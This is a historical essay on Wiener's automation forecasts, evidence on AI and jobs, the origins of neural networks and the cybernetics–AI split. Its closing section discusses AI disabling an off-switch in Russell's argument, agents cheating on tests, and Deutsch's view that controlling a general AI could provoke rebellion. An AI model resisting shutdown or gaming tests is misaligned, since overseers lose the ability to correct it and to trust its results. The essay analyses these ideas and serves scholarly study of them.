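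### Where the reasoning went wrong

Wiener overestimated how quickly companies would adopt the machines. A study of 20 major innovations, done for the commission, found that even after 1945 it took about 14 years on average to get from a basic discovery to a product on sale. Another study, of 12 innovations, found that it then took between 1 and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow the first firm in adopting them. Wiener's own chapter describes an earlier delay of this kind, in which factory owners first used electric motors simply to replace the steam engine and only later realised that giving each machine its own motor allowed a different kind of factory.

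Wiener was also wrong about which part of automation would be difficult. Samuel wrote in 1981 that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had not appreciated how hard it is to connect a computer to the real world, or how much even the most menial factory job depends on vision. A cheap computer is little use on an assembly line if it cannot recognise a bolt lying at an odd angle. The judgement Wiener called low-level had low status but was hard to automate. Almost anyone can pick a part out of a bin, but nobody could explain how in terms that a machine of 1950 could follow.

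Wiener's largest omission was demand. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 radios a week, and new machines let 50 workers make the same number. If the price falls and sales rise to 1,500, the factory needs 75 workers. If sales rise to 2,500, it needs 125. Farming followed the first pattern because people eat only so much. After the war, farm output per hour rose by 5.7 per cent a year but total output by only 1.4 per cent, so farms needed about 4 per cent less labour each year. Office computing was closer to the second pattern. Samuel thought that without businesses' "insatiable demand" for data processing, computers would have displaced far more office workers than factory hands.

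People also moved into new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Wiener assumed that a worker with only routine skills would have nothing to sell, and did not consider that the work on offer might change or that the worker's children would spend longer at school.

His mechanism does appear in local data. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that employment and wages grew less where industries had installed more robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Factory employment had by then fallen from its 1979 peak, though competition from imports also played a large part in the decline. So Wiener's forecast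 was partly premature, but the losses were far smaller than he predicted.

### AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since the spread of generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have hired fewer young people instead of offering them lower pay.

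Critics replied that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies were already cutting back after a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, because a shock to the whole firm should affect them all. The comparison weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, because a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first, with or without AI.

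In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time and gave about 8 per cent of workers new tasks, such as checking whether students had used AI. But the study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work on their own.

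Household surveys show little effect of AI on employment so far. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when earlier computer technologies arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI. They also found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs, which agrees with the payroll study.

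Employers expect AI to cause modest job losses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees in a separate survey expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Both forecasts are guesses, and executives in 1950 would probably not have predicted the next three years very well either.

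These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a large loss in a small group can barely change a national total. If young workers in exposed occupations held 2 per cent of all jobs, losing 13 per cent of them would reduce total employment by about a quarter of one per cent. The unemployment rate often moves that much for other reasons. National statistics can therefore refute a forecast like Wiener's, because unemployment on that scale would be impossible to miss, but they can't show that AI is harmless or that it caused a small rise in unemployment.

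To tell whether AI causes a change in employment, researchers must compare similar workers or firms that differ in their use of AI. Even a good comparison measures only the difference between the two groups. If a firm with AI grows by taking customers from a firm without it, the comparison will show that AI increases employment in firms that use it, even if the industry as a whole lost jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared similar workers in this way in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support. A company gave an AI assistant to some of its 5,172 agents before others, and those with access resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. At that rate, the company could handle the same number of problems with 13 per cent fewer agents, but it would need as many agents as before if customers brought it 15 per cent more problems.

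## What letters and citations show about influence on AI

McCulloch and Pitts directly influenced some of the people who founded AI. Wiener's influence is harder to trace. He did not inspire the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, although a recent textbook claims he did, and John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to distance himself from Wiener. Writers on AI risk now often cite Wiener as a founder of their subject, but most took up his warnings roughly fifty years after he published them.

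### Who inspired the 1943 paper?

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, write that McCulloch and Pitts devised their neuron "inspired by Wiener's Cybernetics program". Wiener had not yet thought of the word "cybernetics" in 1943, though he had published the theory of purpose with Rosenblueth and Bigelow that January. The main ingredients of the nerve-net paper are older:

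| Ingredient | Probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses as events that either happen or do not | McCulloch's psychons, 1920s | His own later essays |
| Formal logic | Logicians and biologists at Yale, 1930s; Pitts's studies in Chicago | McCulloch's letter of 1943; the paper's references |
| Equal time steps, and methods for loops | Rashevsky's group | Papers by Householder and Pitts, from 1941 |
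| Purpose as the reduction of an error | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow | McCulloch's talk of May 1943 |

McCulloch's letter to Ralph Lillie is the best single document because he wrote it while he and Pitts were still working on the paper. Piccinini reports that in the letter McCulloch credited his persistence with logic largely to discussions with the logician Frederic Fitch and the biologist Joseph Woodger. Woodger wanted to derive biology from axioms, as Euclid had done with geometry. According to McCulloch, Woodger left Yale because the biologists' statements were too ambiguous to put into logic.

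Abraham traces the roots further back, to the early 1930s, when McCulloch worked in a state mental hospital with the psychiatrist Eilhard von Domarus. Von Domarus had written a thesis on the logical structure of mind under the philosopher Filmer Northrop. Northrop argued that a science matures when it adopts logic and mathematics, and he named Woodger and Rashevsky as the people doing this for biology.

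McCulloch claimed to have thought about loops long before he met Wiener. As a young hospital doctor in the late 1920s, he wondered whether nerve activity going round a closed circuit caused the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Wiener later gave a similar explanation with the Moth, but McCulloch's account comes from a memoir of the 1970s, and there is no evidence that either man took the idea from the other.

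Wiener and his colleagues probably did influence the short passage about purpose in McCulloch and Pitts's paper. In his letter to Lillie, McCulloch had already called science "the grandest of all feed-back systems", running from the scientist through the world and back. In May 1943 he told a psychiatric society that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had accounted for purpose, and promised that his own work would soon account for reasoning. The December paper then explained purpose as they had but didn't cite them, so its reference list doesn't show Wiener's influence.

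Buchanan and colleagues also write that Wiener's movement influenced nearly all the great theories of the 1940s, including game theory, although von Neumann had proved game theory's central theorem in 1928.

After the paper was written, Pitts moved to MIT to work with Wiener, and von Neumann borrowed the paper's nerve-net notation for his 1945 computer design. Piccinini traces the notation further, to Turing, who cited von Neumann's report in the report on his own computer and was using the same symbols by 1946. The shared notation is good evidence of influence because two people are unlikely to invent the same symbols independently.

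### The break with Wiener

The letters from the 1940s are affectionate. *Would I Had Him with Me Always* (Wilson, 2009) takes its title from a reference McCulloch wrote for Pitts in 1946, which calls Pitts a "charming companion" and a second Lewis Carroll to the McCulloch children. Lettvin wrote from Boston that Pitts was the best friend he had ever had. The evidence for Wiener's affection is weaker, because much of it comes from Lettvin's later recollections. Lettvin remembered that Wiener was desolate after a protégé died in a mountaineering accident, and that he and McCulloch put Pitts on a train to Boston to meet Wiener.

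In 1951 Wiener cut off the whole group. His biographers, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, print a telegram in which he complained to Wiesner about an impertinent letter from Pitts and Lettvin and ended all connection with Wiesner's projects. The telegram establishes the break, but the letter alone hardly explains it. In *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life*, a New York Times review of the biography, Dean writes that historians and even some of Wiener's associates had long puzzled over his reasons.

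Conway and Siegelman's answer depends heavily on interviews they conducted decades later. According to *Dark Hero of the Information Age* in Physics Today, they argue that Wiener's wife, Margaret, hated McCulloch's drinking and free way of life and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depression. They say she therefore told Wiener that several of McCulloch's young men had taken advantage of the Wieners' daughter years earlier. Lettvin, whom they interviewed, suggested that the accusation was a lie.

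The story would explain why Wiener acted so suddenly and gave no reason. But Lettvin belonged to the group she accused, and Margaret Wiener was no longer alive to answer him. In a letter published in The New York Review of Books, a reader complained of one-sided conclusions that "assassinate the characters of their subjects".

People also tidied up the memoirs from this period. Wilson compared a copyedited manuscript of Blum's story about Pitts and Bertrand Russell with the version printed in McCulloch's collected works. Someone, apparently McCulloch's widow, had crossed out the words "in a park". Another copy puts the meeting in a small restaurant, and the printed version gives no place. Wilson thinks the widow wanted to remove any hint of homosexuality, though this is a guess about her motive.

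The break was a loss, because the group had been about to start a new collaboration on the brain, and Pitts never finished his doctoral thesis on large, randomly connected nets, a subject closer to modern neural networks than the 1943 paper was. Physics Today's reviewer agrees with the biographers that the break was the death knell for cybernetics, but the Macy conferences continued until 1953, and McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin published their study of the frog's eye in 1959 without Wiener. In the Soviet Union, cybernetics was only beginning. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, recalls being taken with a Russian translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1968, and says people there used the word for the whole field.

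### A new name

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer project planned for 1956. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) explains that he and Shannon had just collected papers for a book on thinking machines. Shannon wanted a modest title, so they called it *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers that arrived seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, so with the new project's name he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast".

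McCarthy gave another reason elsewhere. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics because he thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. The two reasons are compatible, and both look sincere. But he wrote both down some thirty years later, and he admitted that he had not checked his account of Dartmouth against documents. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which draws on unpublished archives, describes the relationships between the three fields as complex.

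The meeting achieved little. The organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, too late for most people to change their summer plans. Most of those who came stayed briefly and continued their own work. Only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Samuel had one that played checkers.

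McCarthy thought the name mattered more than the meeting. When he and Marvin Minsky told Wiesner in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory at MIT, Wiesner was enthusiastic instead of giving them "a blank stare". Wiesner had also worked with Wiener on the Moth and the hearing glove, so he helped both cybernetics and AI.

People also moved between the fields. Oliver Selfridge shared a one-room apartment with Pitts and Lettvin and later took part in the Dartmouth project. *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023) places Selfridge's programs between cybernetics and the symbolic approach. Minsky told McCarthy that Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him, but Wiener and von Neumann had not, because he disagreed with their ideas. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), the Dartmouth organisers shared an interest in neural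 networks and automata. In *Warren and Walter*, Lettvin thought the 1943 paper most influenced those who later began AI.

The Dartmouth proposal assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". This resembles the rule in Wiener's unpublished 1949 article that a machine can do whatever people do in a clear and intelligible way. McCarthy can hardly have copied the idea from an unpublished article, so a common source is more likely. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann had argued from the McCulloch–Pitts theorems that some neural net can carry out anything people can describe completely and unambiguously.

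### Did AI take the money?

In *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025), Rodemann and Bailie ask why machine learning took so long to return to Wiener's ideas about feedback. They quote the theorist Peter Cariani, who charged in *On the Importance of Being Emergent* (2010) that supporters of symbolic AI had cybernetics defunded. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as statements and rules, which a program manipulates to reason.

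In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do. Papert gave some evidence of a motive in 1988, when he wrote that there had been some hostility behind the work and that they were driven partly by seeing money and research effort wasted on such networks. They ran a laboratory that competed for the same kind of funding.

But most of the money for AI was new, so it did not have to come out of anyone else's budget. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, founded in 1958, set up a computing office in the early 1960s under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who included AI in its programme. McCarthy recalled that ARPA hardly consulted the scientific establishment, but he benefited from the funding, so his account needs checking. Licklider was not hostile to cybernetics either, and had been a guest at a Macy conference.

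Another explanation for the decline of von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois, the main American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s, is its dependence on military grants. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct connection to a military function, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s. AI also lost funding in the 1970s, especially in Britain after a critical government report in 1973.

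Cariani's charge is therefore plausible for some grants to neural-network research but unproven for cybernetics as a whole. To prove it, a historian would need the agencies' records of who advised against which proposals. McCarthy himself recommended such memoranda to historians as a neglected source.

Universities also separated AI and cybernetics, independently of grant cuts. According to *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018), AI researchers settled in computer science departments and cyberneticians in electrical engineering, and hardly anyone moved between them. The organisers of the second international AI conference, in London, decided that later ones would not accept papers purely on pattern recognition. Researchers in that field founded their own conferences, including what is now NeurIPS, where much of modern AI later appeared.

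### The perceptron and its return

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning to the nerve net in the late 1950s with his *perceptron*. Like a McCulloch–Pitts neuron, its output unit fires when its input reaches a threshold. But each input has an adjustable weight. If the unit fires when it should not, the machine lowers the weights of the active inputs, and if the unit fails to fire when it should, the machine raises them.

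Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1 should respond to input B and ignore input A, but starts with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. Each correction is 0.5:

| Input shown | Total | Response | New weight on A | New weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | Fires, wrongly | 0.5 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | Silent, wrongly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0.5 | Silent, wrongly | 0.5 | 1 |

After three corrections, the unit gives the correct output in every case. A alone gives 0.5, which does not make it fire, B alone gives 1, and both together give 1.5.

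Rosenblatt cited the earlier work partly to criticize it. In his 1958 paper on the perceptron, he took the idea of the threshold unit from the tradition of McCulloch and Pitts but rejected its main method, symbolic logic. He argued that it suits nets whose wiring is known exactly, whereas brains vary and nobody knows their wiring in detail, so he used probability instead.

Buchanan and colleagues call the perceptron the first artificial neural network anyone physically built, but Minsky and a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, had already built a small learning net from vacuum tubes in 1951. Rosenblatt's perceptron was much larger, with 400 photocells to sense images and electric motors that turned the dials for its weights.

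A single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn exclusive-or, for the same reason that no single McCulloch–Pitts cell can compute it. McCulloch and Pitts had solved the problem by adding cells between input and output, but Rosenblatt's rule did not say how to correct the weights leading into those cells. *Perceptrons* proved many limits of this kind. Interest was already falling before the book appeared, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

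Neural networks returned in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made *backpropagation* widely known. The method replaces the all-or-none units with graded ones and works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight, including those in the middle of the network, contributed to it. Engineers in control theory had used much the same mathematics around 1960 to calculate the best flight paths for aircraft, but Rumelhart seems to have worked out the method independently.

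The line from McCulloch and Pitts through Rosenblatt to today's networks is therefore real, although each generation discarded much of what it inherited. Later histories simplify it. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) puts Rosenblatt in the same tradition as "Walter McCulloch", a name that combines Warren McCulloch's and Walter Pitts's.

Gurevich quotes the computer scientist Michael Jordan's view that Wiener's agenda now dominates AI under the name McCarthy coined. By that agenda, Jordan means statistics, pattern recognition and control. Buchanan and colleagues similarly call the present a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". These are largely fair descriptions of what researchers do, but they don't show that researchers got these methods from Wiener. Statistics and control engineering both existed before him and developed without him.

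### How the warnings came back

Wiener's 1960 article on learning machines was never completely forgotten. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Wiener had warned that people might understand their machines too late. Weizenbaum thought this had already happened, because large programs had grown patch by patch until nobody understood them. He went further than Wiener, arguing that computers should not make some decisions, such as a judge's, even if they could make them well.

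Weizenbaum's book did not make Wiener an authority on AI risk, and in the 2000s writers on the subject more often started from I. J. Good, a British statistician who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better ones. Wiener became much more prominent in the 2010s, largely through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell quoted Wiener's warning that we should be quite sure the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire.

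Russell agreed with Wiener about the problem but proposed a different answer. Wiener advised people to specify a machine's purpose carefully and keep watching. Russell thinks nobody can specify it completely, so the machine should remain uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine believes that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 40 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −50. Going ahead is worth 24 − 20 = 4 on average. If the owner can recognise a bad plan and switch the machine off, the average rises to 24, so the machine has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and weakens if the owner often judges badly.

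This approach grew out of work Russell published in 1998 on inferring goals from behaviour. He was then studying how to model what animals and people are trying to do, not how to keep machines under control. Wiener gave him a memorable statement of the danger, but not the technical method.

Surveys of alignment research now present the 1960 article as an origin. Shen and colleagues (2023), for example, quote the same sentence in the historical part of *Large Language Model Alignment*. Such a citation proves that they knew the sentence, but they could have found it in Russell without reading the article. It also does not prove that the field would look different if Wiener had never written it. Researchers often choose their predecessors after they have done the work, because an early warning from a famous mathematician makes a young field look serious. A stronger case for influence would need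 a letter, a draft or a technical idea that someone demonstrably took from Wiener.

The 25 essays in *Possible Minds* (2019) discuss Wiener at length, but they are even weaker evidence of influence because the literary agent John Brockman invited scientists, philosophers and artists to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The book is more useful as a record of disagreement. Russell's essay takes its title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from the 1960 article, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, also defends Wiener's warnings.

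Other contributors rejected the alarm. In "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever," the physicist Seth Lloyd said that raw computing power would not by itself produce sophisticated thought. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power, and that it is incoherent to imagine a system clever enough to transform the world but too stupid to see what its makers meant. He is right that solving problems doesn't require a desire for power, but later evidence has weakened his second argument. Agents that cheat on tests often do so with considerable skill, and a system can understand what people meant even if its training didn't reward it for acting accordingly.

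The physicist David Deutsch objected that a machine with truly general intelligence would be a person, and that trying to control its thoughts would be wrong and likely to provoke rebellion. Wiener had used slavery to explain why an intelligent machine may not stay obedient, but Deutsch used it to ask whether people would have any right to its obedience.
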